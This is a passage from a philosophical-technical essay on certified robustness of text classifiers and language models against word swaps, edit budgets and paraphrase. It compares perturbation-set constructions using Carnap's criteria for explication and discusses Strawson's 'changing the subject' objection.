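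*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains why interval bounds work poorly with edit budgets. Interval bounds assume a text of fixed length, which rules out insertions and deletions. Even with substitutions only, an edit can put any character in any position, so the interval for each position must cover every character. Together, the intervals then allow every text of that length. This is one reason earlier work kept to short lists of synonyms.

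Their own method starts from the classifier's margin, the amount by which the score of its chosen label exceeds that of the nearest rival. If a single edit can change the margin by at most G, the certificate covers

margin ÷ G

edits, rounded down. They obtain a value for G by working out how much each layer can magnify a change and multiplying the results, and they train the network to keep G at 1. A margin of 2.7 then certifies two edits.

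The approach needs only one run of the classifier and has no sampling error. On AG News, a collection of news reports in four categories, a convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 38.80 per cent for one character edit and 13.93 per cent for two. Arbitrary edits are therefore hard to certify against, even when only two characters are wrong, which any reader would consider a small change.

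Smoothing can cover edits to words if the random step deletes words instead of replacing them. Two texts that differ in a few places become identical once the deletions have removed all the differences. If the procedure deletes each word with probability p, this happens with probability pʳ after r edits. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the resulting bound in a compact form:

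share of a label after r edits ≥ share before − 1 + pʳ.

Suppose a classifier with two labels labels 95 per cent of the shortened versions correctly. With p = 0.9, the share after five edits is at least 0.95 − 1 + 0.59 = 0.54, still a majority. Six edits could reduce it to 0.48. With p = 0.5, a single edit could remove the majority. A guarantee that covers several edits therefore requires heavy deletion, and at p = 0.9 the classifier receives only about 23 words of a 229-word review.

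A long review may still be intelligible after such treatment, but a single sentence usually isn't. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore varies the deletion rate with the length of the text. This complicates the proof, because inserting or deleting a word changes the length and hence the rate. On four language tasks, the paper reports that the median certified region contained up to 10^30 times as many texts as under the best earlier method, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered text.

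For an average IMDB review, an increase by that factor of 10^30 would correspond to only four or five more edits, because substituting a single word already gives about 11 million variants. Almost all the additional texts would be nonsense, so the size of a certified set is a poor measure of how many real rewordings it covers.

### Certificates for language models

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, apply smoothing to large language models that researchers can reach only by sending them prompts. Their procedure has four steps:

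1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the procedure discards the least important.
2. It makes 1,000 versions of the shortened text by replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms.
3. It groups the versions by their embeddings and keeps only the largest group, on the assumption that versions with a distorted meaning will be scattered among the others.
4. The model answers each remaining version, and the most common answer wins.

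The certificate guarantees that the winning answer stays the same when any d words of the shortened text change, where d is the radius. Synonyms are used only in the random step. The perturbation set allows any replacement words, so it is an edit budget restricted to substitutions.

To bound the effect of the changes, Wang and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one changed word is among those that the random step leaves in place. For a shortened text of n words, of which s stay in place, it is

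Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n,s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The share of any answer can then move by at most γΔ, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, limits how often a changed word that stays in place alters the model's answer. With n = 10 and s = 3, for example, Δ is 0.3 for one changed word and 0.53 for two. If 95 per cent of the versions get the same one of two possible answers and γ is 1, that answer keeps its majority after one change but may lose it after two, so the radius is 1.

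Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each of three collections. The average radius was 1.58 words for SST-2 (short passages from film reviews), 3.51 for AG News and 1.16 for GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Without the grouping step, the averages were slightly lower, at 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05.

These radii depend on assumptions that the procedure does not clearly meet. The proof assumes that two texts are identical once the random step has replaced every word in which they differ. This holds if the replacement depends only on the surrounding words. But if the procedure looks up synonyms of the word it is replacing, "good" and "bad" will lead to different replacements. *SAFER* measures the overlap between sampling lists to deal with this problem.

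The value of γ is also an approximation. By definition it reflects the worst permitted change, but Wang and colleagues estimate it from the answers to the original text, assuming that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a changed word stays in place. This assumption is least plausible for the words that matter most, which are the ones an attacker would change. Setting γ to 1 would avoid the assumption, and would change the results little when nearly all the versions get the same answer. Finally, the radius does not cover the possibility that changing a word in the full text might alter which words remain after the text is shortened. The averages are therefore better read as estimates of robustness than as proofs.

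*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* instead aims for guarantees about random changes to a prompt's layout and random noise in its text. A certificate for one example guarantees that the model answers correctly on at least 90 per cent of that example's altered versions. Under further assumptions, the paper extends this to guarantee a minimum level of performance on altered versions of new examples from the same source.

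The paper attributes much of the damage from random changes to a systematic shift in the model's output scores. It estimates the shift from examples and subtracts it. The correction raised the guarantees for three open models, shown here as averages over tasks, in per cent:

| Model | Layout, original | Layout, corrected | Noise, original | Noise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
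| Olmo-3-7B | 3.7 | 22.9 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.0 | 37.9 | 19.0 | 42.8 |

The guarantees are very conservative. The study used only tasks on which a model scored at least 70 per cent with unaltered prompts, and layout changes reduced Qwen's score by an average of 18 per cent of its value, so its actual performance on altered prompts was far above the guaranteed 2 per cent. The correction also reduced performance on unaltered prompts, by about 1 per cent for Qwen in the noise experiments and by 16 per cent for Llama.

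These population guarantees come closest to laws in Carnap's sense, because they concern prompts that nobody has examined yet. They are also the least like guarantees about rewording.

### Predictions about other texts

A certificate for P(x) logically covers every smaller set within P(x), so a certificate for three word edits also covers any three synonym swaps, from any synonym list. It does not cover the sets that Jia and colleagues use, in which dozens of words may change at once.

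The design of a classifier can extend a certificate further. One of the IMDB classifiers that Jia and colleagues certified averages the vectors of all the words in a review, so it ignores their order. A certificate for this classifier therefore covers every reordering of every text in P(x), including those that reverse the meaning, such as "the film is not good, it is bad" for "the film is not bad, it is good". This wider guarantee needs no extra proof, but it reveals a defect in the classifier.

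Little more follows logically from a certificate on P(x). Given any classifier with such a certificate, one can define another that gives the same label as the first to every text in P(x) and a different label from the first to every other text. Both have the same certificate, so a prediction about rewordings outside P(x) has to rely on evidence about how trained classifiers behave.

The evidence is best for new texts of the same kind. Jia and colleagues drew their 1,000 test reviews at random from IMDB's test set. Their certified accuracy of 74.2 per cent on that sample gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 71 to 77 per cent for the whole set. One can also run the proof on each new review, but if nobody has labelled the review yet, the proof can show only that the classifier gives the same label across the perturbation set, not that the label is correct.

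A certified accuracy describes one classifier on one kind of text and is not a general property of the method. With convolutional networks, *SAFER* reported a certified accuracy of 81.16 per cent on IMDB but only 24.92 per cent on Amazon product reviews. The Amazon task is harder, with five labels instead of two, and the classifiers were trained separately.

There is some evidence that robustness transfers between different changes of the same type. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* estimated the correction from one group of prompt layouts and tested it on others. The correction recovered an average of 93 per cent of the lost performance for Qwen, 68 per cent for Olmo and 20 per cent for Llama, where results varied enormously between tasks. These results concern the correction and not the certificates, but they show that robustness to some layouts can extend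 to unfamiliar ones, though it does not always.

Wang and colleagues provide a weak test of whether certificates predict resistance to attack. They compared their method with two earlier ones, RanMASK and SelfDenoise. On AG News, the average certified radius was 2.78 words for RanMASK, 3.08 for SelfDenoise and 3.51 for theirs. They then used two programs that search for harmful changes to attack a different model, Vicuna, under each method. On AG News, the first program succeeded in 47.1 per cent of cases under RanMASK, 34.4 under SelfDenoise and 29.8 under theirs. The methods ranked the same with the second program, and with both programs on SST-2. So methods with larger radii were harder to attack, even on another model. But three methods are too few to establish a pattern, and the attacks may have used changes that the certificates already covered.

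Human paraphrase is the most important case, but the main certification experiments provide no direct evidence about it. Neither Jia and colleagues nor *SAFER* nor Wang and colleagues report whether certified texts keep their labels more often than uncertified ones when people rewrite them. Jia and colleagues do not predict that they would. They describe robustness to their swaps as necessary but not sufficient for a model that truly understands language. Even "necessary" is too strong where a list contains swaps that change the correct label, because a model that understood the text would change its answer after those swaps.

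Indirect evidence gives reasons for doubt. Training with interval bounds mostly did not help La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's small networks handle negation or sarcasm, and even training on whole paraphrases did not reliably prepare Pinneri and Louizos's guard models for unfamiliar styles.

*Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) compares the effects of synonym swaps and paraphrase on an uncertified detector of AI-written text. Its accuracy declined gradually as synonyms replaced more of the words, but more sharply as paraphrases replaced more of the sentences. Stability under swaps was therefore a poor guide to stability under paraphrase. However, the detector is an awkward test case because its labels depend on who wrote the text, so a thorough rewrite could change the correct label as well as the wording.

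A direct test would also have to control for the classifier's confidence. Certificates go to texts on which the classifier favours one label by a comfortable margin, and such texts may be stable under paraphrase for that reason alone. In the study by Jia and colleagues, the robust IMDB classifier had been more than 70 per cent confident in only 14 per cent of the cases where swaps made it fail. The larger Llama Guard model that Pinneri and Louizos tested was also far more stable on replies it had rated clearly safe. Since confidence can be measured without a proof or a perturbation set, a certificate would be fruitful for prediction only if it improved on the predictions we can already make about paraphrases from confidence alone.

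## Simplicity, and how the four criteria pull against one another

Carnap's remaining criterion, simplicity, directly affects what researchers can prove. Interval bounds take little compute for word lists because the set's form lets each word vary independently of the others. As Brun points out, Carnap meant syntactic simplicity, which is about how simple the form of definitions and laws is, not about assuming that few kinds of things exist.

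Carnap treated simplicity only as a tie-breaker, but later philosophers have disagreed about its importance. Brun cites Nelson Goodman, who gave it a pivotal role in judging theories.

### How much weight simplicity deserves

Word lists illustrate the case for ranking simplicity higher. Because the lists are simple in form, a proof that covers 10^31 texts can take little computation, and a critic can read the lists in full.

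Simple rules can also be more accurate than one would expect. In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) discuss formulas that make predictions from a few measurements. In one typical study, trained counsellors predicted students' grades after a 45-minute interview. They also had access to school grades, several aptitude tests and a personal statement. A formula using only the school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. Dutilh Novaes and Reck think such formulas work partly because they exclude irrelevant details.

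But researchers had checked those formulas against the grades that students got. A simple perturbation set needs a similar check against readers' judgements, and word lists have mostly done badly in such checks. The simplest sets are also among the worst. "All texts" is a shorter definition than any list of synonyms, but no useful classifier could be certified on that set. Giving simplicity extra weight would also count one advantage twice, because proofs that need little computation already count towards fruitfulness.

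Simplicity is hard to measure, too. One could count the numbers that a researcher has to choose:

- Pooled synonyms from WordNet need none.
- The word lists of Jia and colleagues need four: the number of neighbours, the distance limit, the length of the passage that the language model scores, and the threshold of the filter.
- An edit budget needs one, the number of edits.
- A cube around a sentence's embedding needs one, its half-width ε. A box around a sentence and its rewordings needs none once the rewordings exist, but in 30 dimensions it takes 60 numbers to store.
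- A stored list of paraphrases needs none, because the list is the definition. A paraphrase generator needs at least the number of paraphrases, the sampling settings and the threshold of any filter.

This count leaves out the models and data that the definitions rely on. The smallest embedding model that Casadio and colleagues used has 22 million parameters, and the formula E(x′) ∈ R is short only because the letter E stands for all of them. WordNet and the vectors for 50,000 words are also large. Only the edit budget is simple whether or not we count these, and it permits deleting "not". Carnap's low ranking of simplicity therefore seems right for perturbation sets, although the form of a set still greatly affects the number of proofs.

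### When one swap depends on another

Checking each swap in the context of the others would make a set more similar to what readers accept, but harder to use in a proof. Suppose that in "a dull and boring film", "tedious" can replace either adjective but not both, because no reader would accept "a tedious and tedious film". The set then contains three versions: "dull and boring", "tedious and boring", and "dull and tedious".

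No pair of word lists gives exactly these three, because lists that allow "tedious" in each position also allow it in both at once. The set is not a product of lists, so a proof can no longer treat it word by word.

Consider a classifier that adds up word scores and labels a review negative if the total is below zero. "Dull" and "boring" score −0.5 each, "tedious" scores −0.1, and the rest of the review contributes 0.4. The three allowed versions have totals of −0.6, −0.2 and −0.2, so the classifier labels them all negative. But a verifier that treats the positions separately takes the highest score in each and gets

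0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2.

The proof fails because of a text that isn't in the set. Interval bounds have the same limitation in larger networks because they record which words can occur in each position but not which can occur together. They therefore always cover at least the smallest product of lists that contains the set.

A verifier could examine combinations instead, but there are far too many if any word may depend on any other. The problem is more manageable if only neighbouring words depend on each other. Suppose that 103 consecutive words have one alternative each, and that a rule forbids changing two adjacent words. About 4 × 10^21 texts remain. For a classifier that adds up scores, a program can work from left to right and keep two running totals, the highest so far with the latest word changed and the highest so far with it unchanged. It finds the exact maximum in about 200 updates.

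Casadio and colleagues describe a related method from 2021, Abstract Recursive Certification, for networks that process one word at a time. It stores the network's internal states for altered texts with the same opening words, so the calculations don't have to be repeated. There is no obvious equivalent for models such as BERT, in which every word can affect how the model processes every other word.

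The scores and the rule about adjacent words are invented, so they show why a classifier can lose certificates when the sets depend on context, but not how many a real classifier would lose. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by judging each swap against the original text alone.

### Exact lists and ambiguous words

Lists that ignore word sense give "flat" the same replacements in "a flat tyre" and "a flat performance", and Chiang and Lee's counts suggest that this is a common source of bad swaps.

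Exactness doesn't require ignoring word sense. A program that identifies the sense of each word and then looks up synonyms for that sense is just as exact, because the same version of the program can give the same list every time. If it runs on the original text before any swaps, each position still has its own fixed list, so interval bounds still work. However, the definition becomes less simple and includes the program's mistakes. Ignoring word sense is therefore mainly a concession to simplicity, and researchers could largely avoid it.

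Exactness conflicts with similarity where readers are undecided about a swap, because the set has to include the swap or leave it out. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace this objection to Strawson and other critics of Carnap, who held that an exact concept necessarily misrepresents an inexact one. They think the most promising reply is that exactness is worth having only where it is fruitful. It is fruitful in certification because a proof needs a definite set.

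### Region size and coverage

Casadio and colleagues measured a conflict between fruitfulness and similarity. They wanted to certify two small classifiers that screen messages before a chatbot answers them. One recognises questions about whether the chatbot is human, because some legislation forbids chatbots from misleading people about this. The other recognises medical queries, which a chatbot may need to avoid answering.

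The robot data contain 3,400 sentences that ask or might ask about the chatbot's identity, and 3,400 that do not. The medical data contain 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 other queries. In the main experiments, Sentence-BERT supplied the embeddings and a small network with 30 inputs classified them. The proofs cover the small network but not Sentence-BERT.

The study uses two main measures. Verifiability is the share of regions in which a verifier proves that every point gets the intended label. Generalisability is the share of unseen sentences whose points lie in the regions. Casadio and colleagues created the unseen sentences by automatically adding typing errors to the originals and changing their words, such as by deleting, repeating or reordering them. They also added negations to the robot questions and used a language model called Polyjuice to rewrite the medical queries. This gave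 144,500 robot questions and 11,209 medical queries.

Their first regions took no account of rewordings. They drew cubes of two sizes around the individual sentences, and one large box around all the sentences with the intended label, which they then shrank to exclude sentences with the other label. With a verifier called ERAN, the results in per cent were:

| Region | Robot questions: regions verified | Robot questions: unseen sentences inside | Medical queries: regions verified | Medical queries: unseen sentences inside |
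|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cubes (ε = 0.005) | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Larger cubes (ε = 0.05) | 0.00 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| One large box | 0.00 | 50.91 | 0.00 | 37.13 |

The small cubes have the most proofs but contain hardly any new sentences, only 10 of the 11,209 unseen queries in the medical data. A proof about such a cube therefore covers little text beyond the original sentence. The larger cubes are ten times as wide, so their volume in 30 dimensions is 10^30 times as large, and nearly all the proofs about them fail.

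Casadio and colleagues then based the regions on altered sentences. For each robot question, they made six versions by changing words and drew a box around the points for all seven sentences. For each medical query, they used rewrites from Polyjuice. The robot boxes had about the same average volume as the larger cubes. The medical boxes had about 200 times the volume, though in 30 dimensions this requires sides only about 19 per cent longer.

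These boxes did better than the larger cubes. Marabou, a more precise verifier than ERAN, verified 11.69 per cent of the robot boxes but only 1.79 per cent of the cubes. The boxes also contained more of the unseen questions, 47.67 per cent against 38.47. For medical queries, Marabou verified 61.57 per cent of the boxes and 37.96 per cent of the cubes, while the boxes and cubes contained almost equal shares of the unseen queries, 28.74 and 28.49 per cent.

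A region's shape therefore matters as well as its size. The single large box for robot questions has about 2 × 10^16 times the combined volume of the boxes around individual questions, but contains only three percentage points more of the unseen questions.

The coverage figures are generous, however. Casadio and colleagues made the unseen sentences with some of the same rules they used to build the boxes. They left out synonym swaps, and the unseen robot questions in this experiment include no paraphrases. The figures therefore measure coverage of typing errors and small edits more than coverage of rewording. The 47.67 per cent also includes sentences in all the boxes, although Marabou could verify only about one box in nine.

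The training procedure searched each box for points that the network classified badly, then trained the network on them. Without changing the boxes, this raised the share that could be verified from 11.69 to 45.12 per cent for robot questions and from 61.57 to 82.24 per cent for medical queries. Accuracy on unaltered test sentences fell by only about one percentage point in each case. Adding the altered sentences to the training data did not work as well, and for medical queries it reduced the share of verified boxes to 38.22 per cent.

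The choice of verifier also made a large difference. For the same network and medical boxes, CORA found proofs for 29.10 per cent of the boxes, ERAN for 57.36, Marabou for 82.24 and αβ-CROWN for 88.41. CORA's share rose to 55.73 per cent when Casadio and colleagues replaced the boxes with zonotopes, which can have slanted sides and fit the points more tightly.

### Wrong sentences inside verified regions

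A verified region may contain a sentence that ought to have the other label. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error, and they measure the share of regions that contain at least one such sentence. In this experiment they used 16 alterations of each sentence, including rephrasings by the language model Vicuna, and checked whether any altered sentences from the other class fell inside the verified regions.

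The problem was rare. In the worst case, 3 of the 3,400 robot regions (0.09 per cent) and none of the 989 medical regions contained a wrong sentence. But the 3,400 appear to include regions without a proof. Marabou had verified only 21.89 per cent of them, or about 744, so the rate among verified regions would be about 0.4 per cent. Some of the errors may come from doubtful labels. For example, the robot data classify the scrambled question "are robot you you a" as not asking about the chatbot's identity.

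The test also cannot detect labelling errors. If Vicuna rephrases a robot question so badly that it is no longer about the chatbot's identity, it still counts as a robot question. Two annotators checked a sample of 50 rephrasings. One judged that 20 per cent had lost the correct label and the other 24 per cent, though they often disagreed about which ones. At those rates, about 2,400 to 2,900 of the 12,223 rephrasings used in the evaluation would have the wrong label, and any that fell inside a verified region would raise the generalisability score instead of counting as errors.

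Casadio and colleagues also removed altered sentences whose embeddings were too unlike the original's, then retrained the network. This made the regions smaller, but the share of robot regions with a proof rose from 15.92 to 21.89 per cent, and the share of unseen robot questions inside verified regions rose from 19.00 to 21.65 per cent. For medical queries, this second share was 70.6 per cent after filtering. The number of regions with an embedding error increased from one to three.

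The filter did little to remove negated sentences. It removed only 131 of the 17,340 robot questions that had words changed. If the six word-changing rules each produced an equal share of those questions, at least 95 per cent of the sentences from the negation rule remained. This does little harm in the robot data, because "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about the chatbot's identity. In film reviews, the same filter would let through many sentences that negation had turned from praise into criticism.

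### The paradox of adequate formalization

Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that similarity and fruitfulness conflict whenever someone formalizes an informal idea. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A formal concept has to be similar enough to the informal one to concern the same subject and serve the same purposes.
2. It is fruitful if it gives results that the informal concept could not give, or could give only with much more difficulty.
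3. It can do this only because it differs from the informal concept.
4. A fruitful explication therefore aims at a mismatch, while similarity requires a match.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck call this the paradox of adequate formalization and regard it as a form of the paradox of analysis. Carnap answered the older paradox by requiring similarity instead of identity and by valuing fruitfulness more. But he didn't give up similarity completely, so they think a tension remains. A referee suggested the milder view that explication involves trade-offs between criteria. Dutilh Novaes and Reck reject this view as too weak, because similarity remains an important requirement.

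One of their examples is Aristotle's definition of a deductive argument, which was more exact than the debating practices behind it but left out arguments from analogy and example. His formal system was narrower still, covering only two-premise arguments whose sentences took one of four standard forms. Perturbation sets have narrowed in a similar way, from paraphrases to word swaps, and from swaps in context to fixed lists of swaps.

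Part of the conflict between coverage and proof would remain with any verifier. A certificate for a perturbation set also holds for every subset of it, so adding texts to the set can increase coverage but never the number of certificates.

How many certificates are lost depends on which texts one adds, though. If the verifier were perfect and the classifier labelled every real rewording correctly, adding real rewordings to the set would lose no certificates and would make each one more useful. Adding texts with a different correct label would lose certificates and make the set less similar to what readers accept. In this ideal case, similarity and fruitfulness favour the same set.

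The experiments by Casadio and colleagues also suggest that much of the conflict comes from current methods. For robot questions, regions based on altered sentences did better on both measures than cubes of about the same volume. For the medical boxes, changing only the verifier tripled the number of proofs. The difficulty with context-dependent swaps also comes partly from the weakness of interval bounds, since an exact calculation is possible in simple cases.

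The claim that fruitfulness comes from a mismatch also fits certification poorly. Zoologists gained general truths by leaving whales out of *piscis*, but the new knowledge a certificate gives about a classifier comes from the proof, not from differences between the perturbation set and readers' judgements. Edit budgets are an exception, because ignoring meaning gives them a scale for how much change a classifier withstands, which the ordinary idea of rewording lacks. For the other constructions, the milder view that Dutilh Novaes and Reck reject seems to fit the evidence better.

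### One sentence under five definitions

The conflicts are easier to compare using one short review, "The acting is not flat", which is mild praise. Readers would probably accept "The acting is not lifeless" and "There is life in the acting" as rewordings. But "flat" can also describe a surface, and deleting "not" turns the praise into criticism.

Suppose a dictionary gives "lifeless" as a synonym for the intended sense of "flat", and "level" and "even" as synonyms for the sense that applies to surfaces. A rule that pools the senses gives four versions of the review. One of them, "The acting is not even", suggests that the acting is uneven, which is a criticism. A classifier that labels all four versions correctly therefore cannot have a certificate. A rule restricted to the intended sense leaves only "flat" and "lifeless". Neither rule produces "There is life in the acting".

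Embedding neighbours have a similar problem, because each spelling has a single vector for all its senses. Suppose the neighbours of "flat" include "smooth". "The acting is not smooth" is a natural sentence, so a filter that checks only how probable the words are may well accept it, although it too is criticism. If "not" has no neighbours, it at least remains in every version.

An edit budget does not prevent edits from removing the negation. One word edit deletes "not", and one character edit changes it to "now". Reaching "There is life in the acting" takes six word edits, but a budget of six also allows every text of up to six words, including "I hated this film".

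The result for an embedding region depends on which sentences the researchers enclose. One of the rules that Casadio and colleagues used for robot questions deletes a random word, which can produce "The acting is flat". If this version helps to define the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels it. A box around good paraphrases might exclude it, but the only way to find out is to compute its embedding.

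A language model could write "There is life in the acting", because it can change the order and number of words. It could also take "flat" literally. Vicuna made this kind of mistake with the medical query "Where did my period go??", which it rephrased as a request for help finding something lost. It also turned "Hair loss!" into "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!" Readers can remove such items from a short list before anyone uses it, but a certificate for the list doesn't cover any other wording, even a natural one.

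### Grading the constructions

Brun finds no exact rules for balancing the criteria, so an overall assessment requires judgement. The grades below are rough and assume that the purpose is certification. A careful version of a construction could deserve a better grade than the typical version.

| Construction | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary synonyms, all senses pooled | Poor: includes synonyms for the wrong sense and omits changes of order and length | Good: anyone with the same edition gets the same set | Good: words vary independently, so many proofs succeed | Good: a look-up rule with no numbers to choose, though it relies on a large dictionary |
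| Embedding neighbours in fixed lists | Poor for meaning, fair for labels: many swaps change the claim but leave the verdict alone | Good: a formula settles membership once the settings are public | Good: the product form allows proofs about enormous sets | Fair: a simple product, but with four numbers to choose and two trained models |
| Edit budget | Poor: one edit can remove a negation, while a real paraphrase may need many edits | Good: a standard algorithm computes the distance | Fair: general theorems and a useful scale, but practical budgets cover few full paraphrases | Good: one number and no trained model |
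| Embedding region around altered sentences | Fair: can include unseen variants, but also sentences that have lost the meaning | Fair: one can test any sentence but cannot list the members | Fair: proofs cover unseen sentences, but only for a small network behind a fixed embedding model | Poor: many stored numbers for each sentence and a large embedding model |
| Stored paraphrases | Fair: allows changes of order and length, but omits most rewordings and needs checking for errors | Fair: definite for the stored texts, with no rule for a new text | Poor: checking the list proves nothing about other wordings | Poor: no definition shorter than the list itself |

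## Whether replacing the everyday notion changes the subject

None of the constructions above was graded "good" for similarity. Carnap would have treated this as one drawback among several, but P. F. Strawson thought that a poor match could defeat the purpose of replacing the everyday notion. He argued this in a 1963 volume of essays on Carnap's philosophy that also includes Carnap's replies.

### Strawson's objection

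Strawson accepted that constructed concepts can be useful in science, but he objected to offering them to people whose questions are about ordinary concepts. He compared this to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart (quoted in Justus 2011, *Carnap on concept determination*). Even an accurate textbook wouldn't answer that person's question, because it isn't about physiology.

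Österblom discusses one of Strawson's examples, warmth. The same object can feel warm to one person and cold to another, and a philosopher may wonder whether the object is therefore really neither. Carnap's explicatum for warmth is temperature. A thermometer may show that the object is at 30 degrees, but this doesn't explain how either person's feeling relates to the object. Strawson concluded that to lay down rules for exact scientific concepts is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject".

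According to Justus, Strawson thought a constructed concept could clarify the ordinary one only if we had a clear account of how the two are related, which requires an accurate description of the ordinary concept. The rules of the constructed concept cannot supply that description. The objection is hard to dismiss because, without the description, nobody can tell how much of the original question the construction has answered.

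Suppose a landlord uses a classifier to sort tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine. A tenant whose request the classifier labelled routine asks whether wording it differently would have changed the label. The landlord shows her a certificate proving that no combination of swaps from certain word lists would have done so. Her question was about rewordings in general, but the certificate covers only those swaps. It doesn't establish how the lists relate to the ways she might have written the request, because the proof would work the same way whatever words they contained.

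If the tenant has a particular rewording in mind, she doesn't need a certificate, because the landlord can run the classifier on it. Certificates are useful for rewordings that nobody has written down yet. But a certificate covers only the rewordings in its perturbation set, and sets built from word lists leave out most of the rewordings people might write.

### Carnap's reply

Carnap answered that an explicatum replaces the explicandum only for certain purposes. Natural language, he wrote, is like a crude pocketknife, useful for a hundred different jobs. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome instead, and nobody accuses the bacteriologist of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly.

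He also doubted Strawson's assumption that people with philosophical puzzles know how to use the words in question. Österblom recounts his example, Zeno's paradoxes of motion. In one of them, a runner must cover half the distance to a wall, then half of what remains, and so on without end, so it seems that the runner can never arrive. The puzzle uses only ordinary words, but its solution needs the mathematical concept of a limit, which gives

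1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

Here the constructed concept does answer the original question. The puzzle came from the mistaken inference that infinitely many positive distances must add up to an infinite distance.

Carnap thought Strawson relied on a sharp separation between everyday and scientific concepts, but Carnap saw "no sharp boundary line but a continuous transition". People use clock times and temperatures in daily life without feeling that they have changed languages. Similarly, some ideas fall between "putting it another way" and the formula for a perturbation set, such as replacing a word with a synonym from a dictionary, which the tenant would understand at once.

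Patrick Maher, who defends explication on other grounds, found the pocketknife analogy unconvincing. He objected that the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, and that a microtome doesn't help someone who wants to learn how to use a pocketknife. Österblom suggests in reply that some problems arise because people expect the pocketknife to do more than it can.

That seems right about Zeno, but the tenant isn't confused. Her question is clear enough for practical purposes, and the landlord could partly answer it by trying ten natural rewordings. The continuous transition doesn't help her much either, because it concerns how precise concepts are, and a concept only slightly more precise than the everyday notion can still leave out most of what she might have written. Carnap's appeal to purposes is the stronger part of his reply, but whether it succeeds depends on whose purpose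 the certificate serves.

### Describing a concept or improving it

Justus defends Carnap by distinguishing two aims. If we want to describe a concept people already have, we should study how they use it, and explication is the wrong method. If we want better concepts for finding things out, ordinary usage has no special authority, and Justus argues that the success of science favours Carnap's approach. He also thinks Carnap and Strawson had more in common than their dispute suggests, because the first step of an explication, clarifying the explicandum, can draw on the kind of description Strawson wanted.

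His main example is ecological stability, a descendant of the old idea of a balance of nature. One explicatum comes from mathematics. Let x(t) describe an ecological community at time t, and let x* be its equilibrium. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that

if |x(t₀) − x*| < δ, then |x(t) − x*| < ε at all times t from t₀ onwards.

Under one explicatum, a community is stable if it stays close to equilibrium after a small enough disturbance at time t₀. Another, from the ecologist David Tilman, divides the community's average total biomass over time by its standard deviation. A meadow with an average of 200 grams per square metre and a standard deviation of 20 would score 10.

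Ecologists can measure Tilman's quantity in the field, whereas checking the Lyapunov condition directly would mean watching a community indefinitely. But Tilman's definition doesn't refer to how a community responds to disturbance, which Justus considers essential to the idea of stability, so it may not be similar enough to the explicandum.

There is a similar choice in certification. A certificate, like the Lyapunov condition, covers every case within some range, while the share of sampled paraphrases that keep their label is a measurement, like Tilman's. Either can legitimately replace part of the everyday idea of robustness, but it would be a mistake to report one as if it were the whole. An ecologist would make the same mistake by presenting a steady biomass as proof that a meadow can recover from drought.

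Justus's defence is about concepts for inquiry. He agrees with Strawson that precise concepts will probably never replace most of the imprecise ones people use in everyday communication. His argument therefore supports a researcher who uses word lists to compare two training methods more than it supports a landlord who uses the result to reassure a tenant.

### Berries and permitted deviations

Brun answers the objection with the example of berries. Botanists don't count strawberries or blackberries as berries, but they do count bananas and aubergines. From a cook's point of view, the botanist has changed the subject. Brun thinks this shows only that the botanical concept is inadequate for cooking. To prevent such mismatches, an explication's conditions of similarity should specify which deviations from ordinary use are acceptable for the task. What counts as changing the subject then has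 to be worked out case by case. Brun concedes that Strawson has a valid point when people are investigating the ordinary concept itself.

His account of mineral hardness shows how such conditions work. On Friedrich Mohs's scale, one mineral is harder than another if it can leave a visible scratch on the other. In ordinary speech, "hard" can also mean that something resists bending or breaking. The explication leaves out these senses because it is meant to help people identify minerals with a reliable, easy test. Someone who wants to know whether a stone will survive a fall needs a different concept.

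A technical concept's harmless deviation from the everyday one can become dangerous when both use the same word. If a guest allergic to strawberries asks whether a tart contains berries, a botanist could look at the strawberries on top and truthfully say no. Like the botanist's concept of a berry, word lists differ from the everyday concept in both what they leave out and what they let in. They can leave out "There is life in the acting" as a rewording of "The acting is not flat", and they can let in "The acting is not even".

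For some users neither deviation matters. Suppose the operator of a spam filter knows that a program disguises messages by swapping words from a published table. The operator can't predict which swaps the program will choose, but every disguised message will be in the perturbation set built from that table. Paraphrases that the program cannot write are irrelevant to this threat. Clumsy swaps belong in the set, because the program will make them and the message will still be spam. Carnap's reply succeeds here because the certificate is explicitly limited to this set, and the operator doesn't need the set to match ordinary rewording.

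The tenant has no such assurance that her next message will stay within the lists. A certificate that specifies the lists is accurate, but it still doesn't answer her question. If the landlord then tells her that the system is "robust to paraphrase", the proof doesn't support that claim, because the claim uses the everyday notion of paraphrase, which the perturbation set replaced to make a proof possible.

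### How certification papers word their claims

Jia and colleagues carefully limit their main claim to word substitutions. In the abstract, they mention paraphrasing as one kind of change that keeps the label, then narrow the subject to a family of changes that replace words with similar ones. They claim that the models are "provably robust to all word substitutions in this family". The title also refers to word substitutions, and in the conclusion they hope for future models that can withstand a wider and "harder-to-characterize space of possible attacks".

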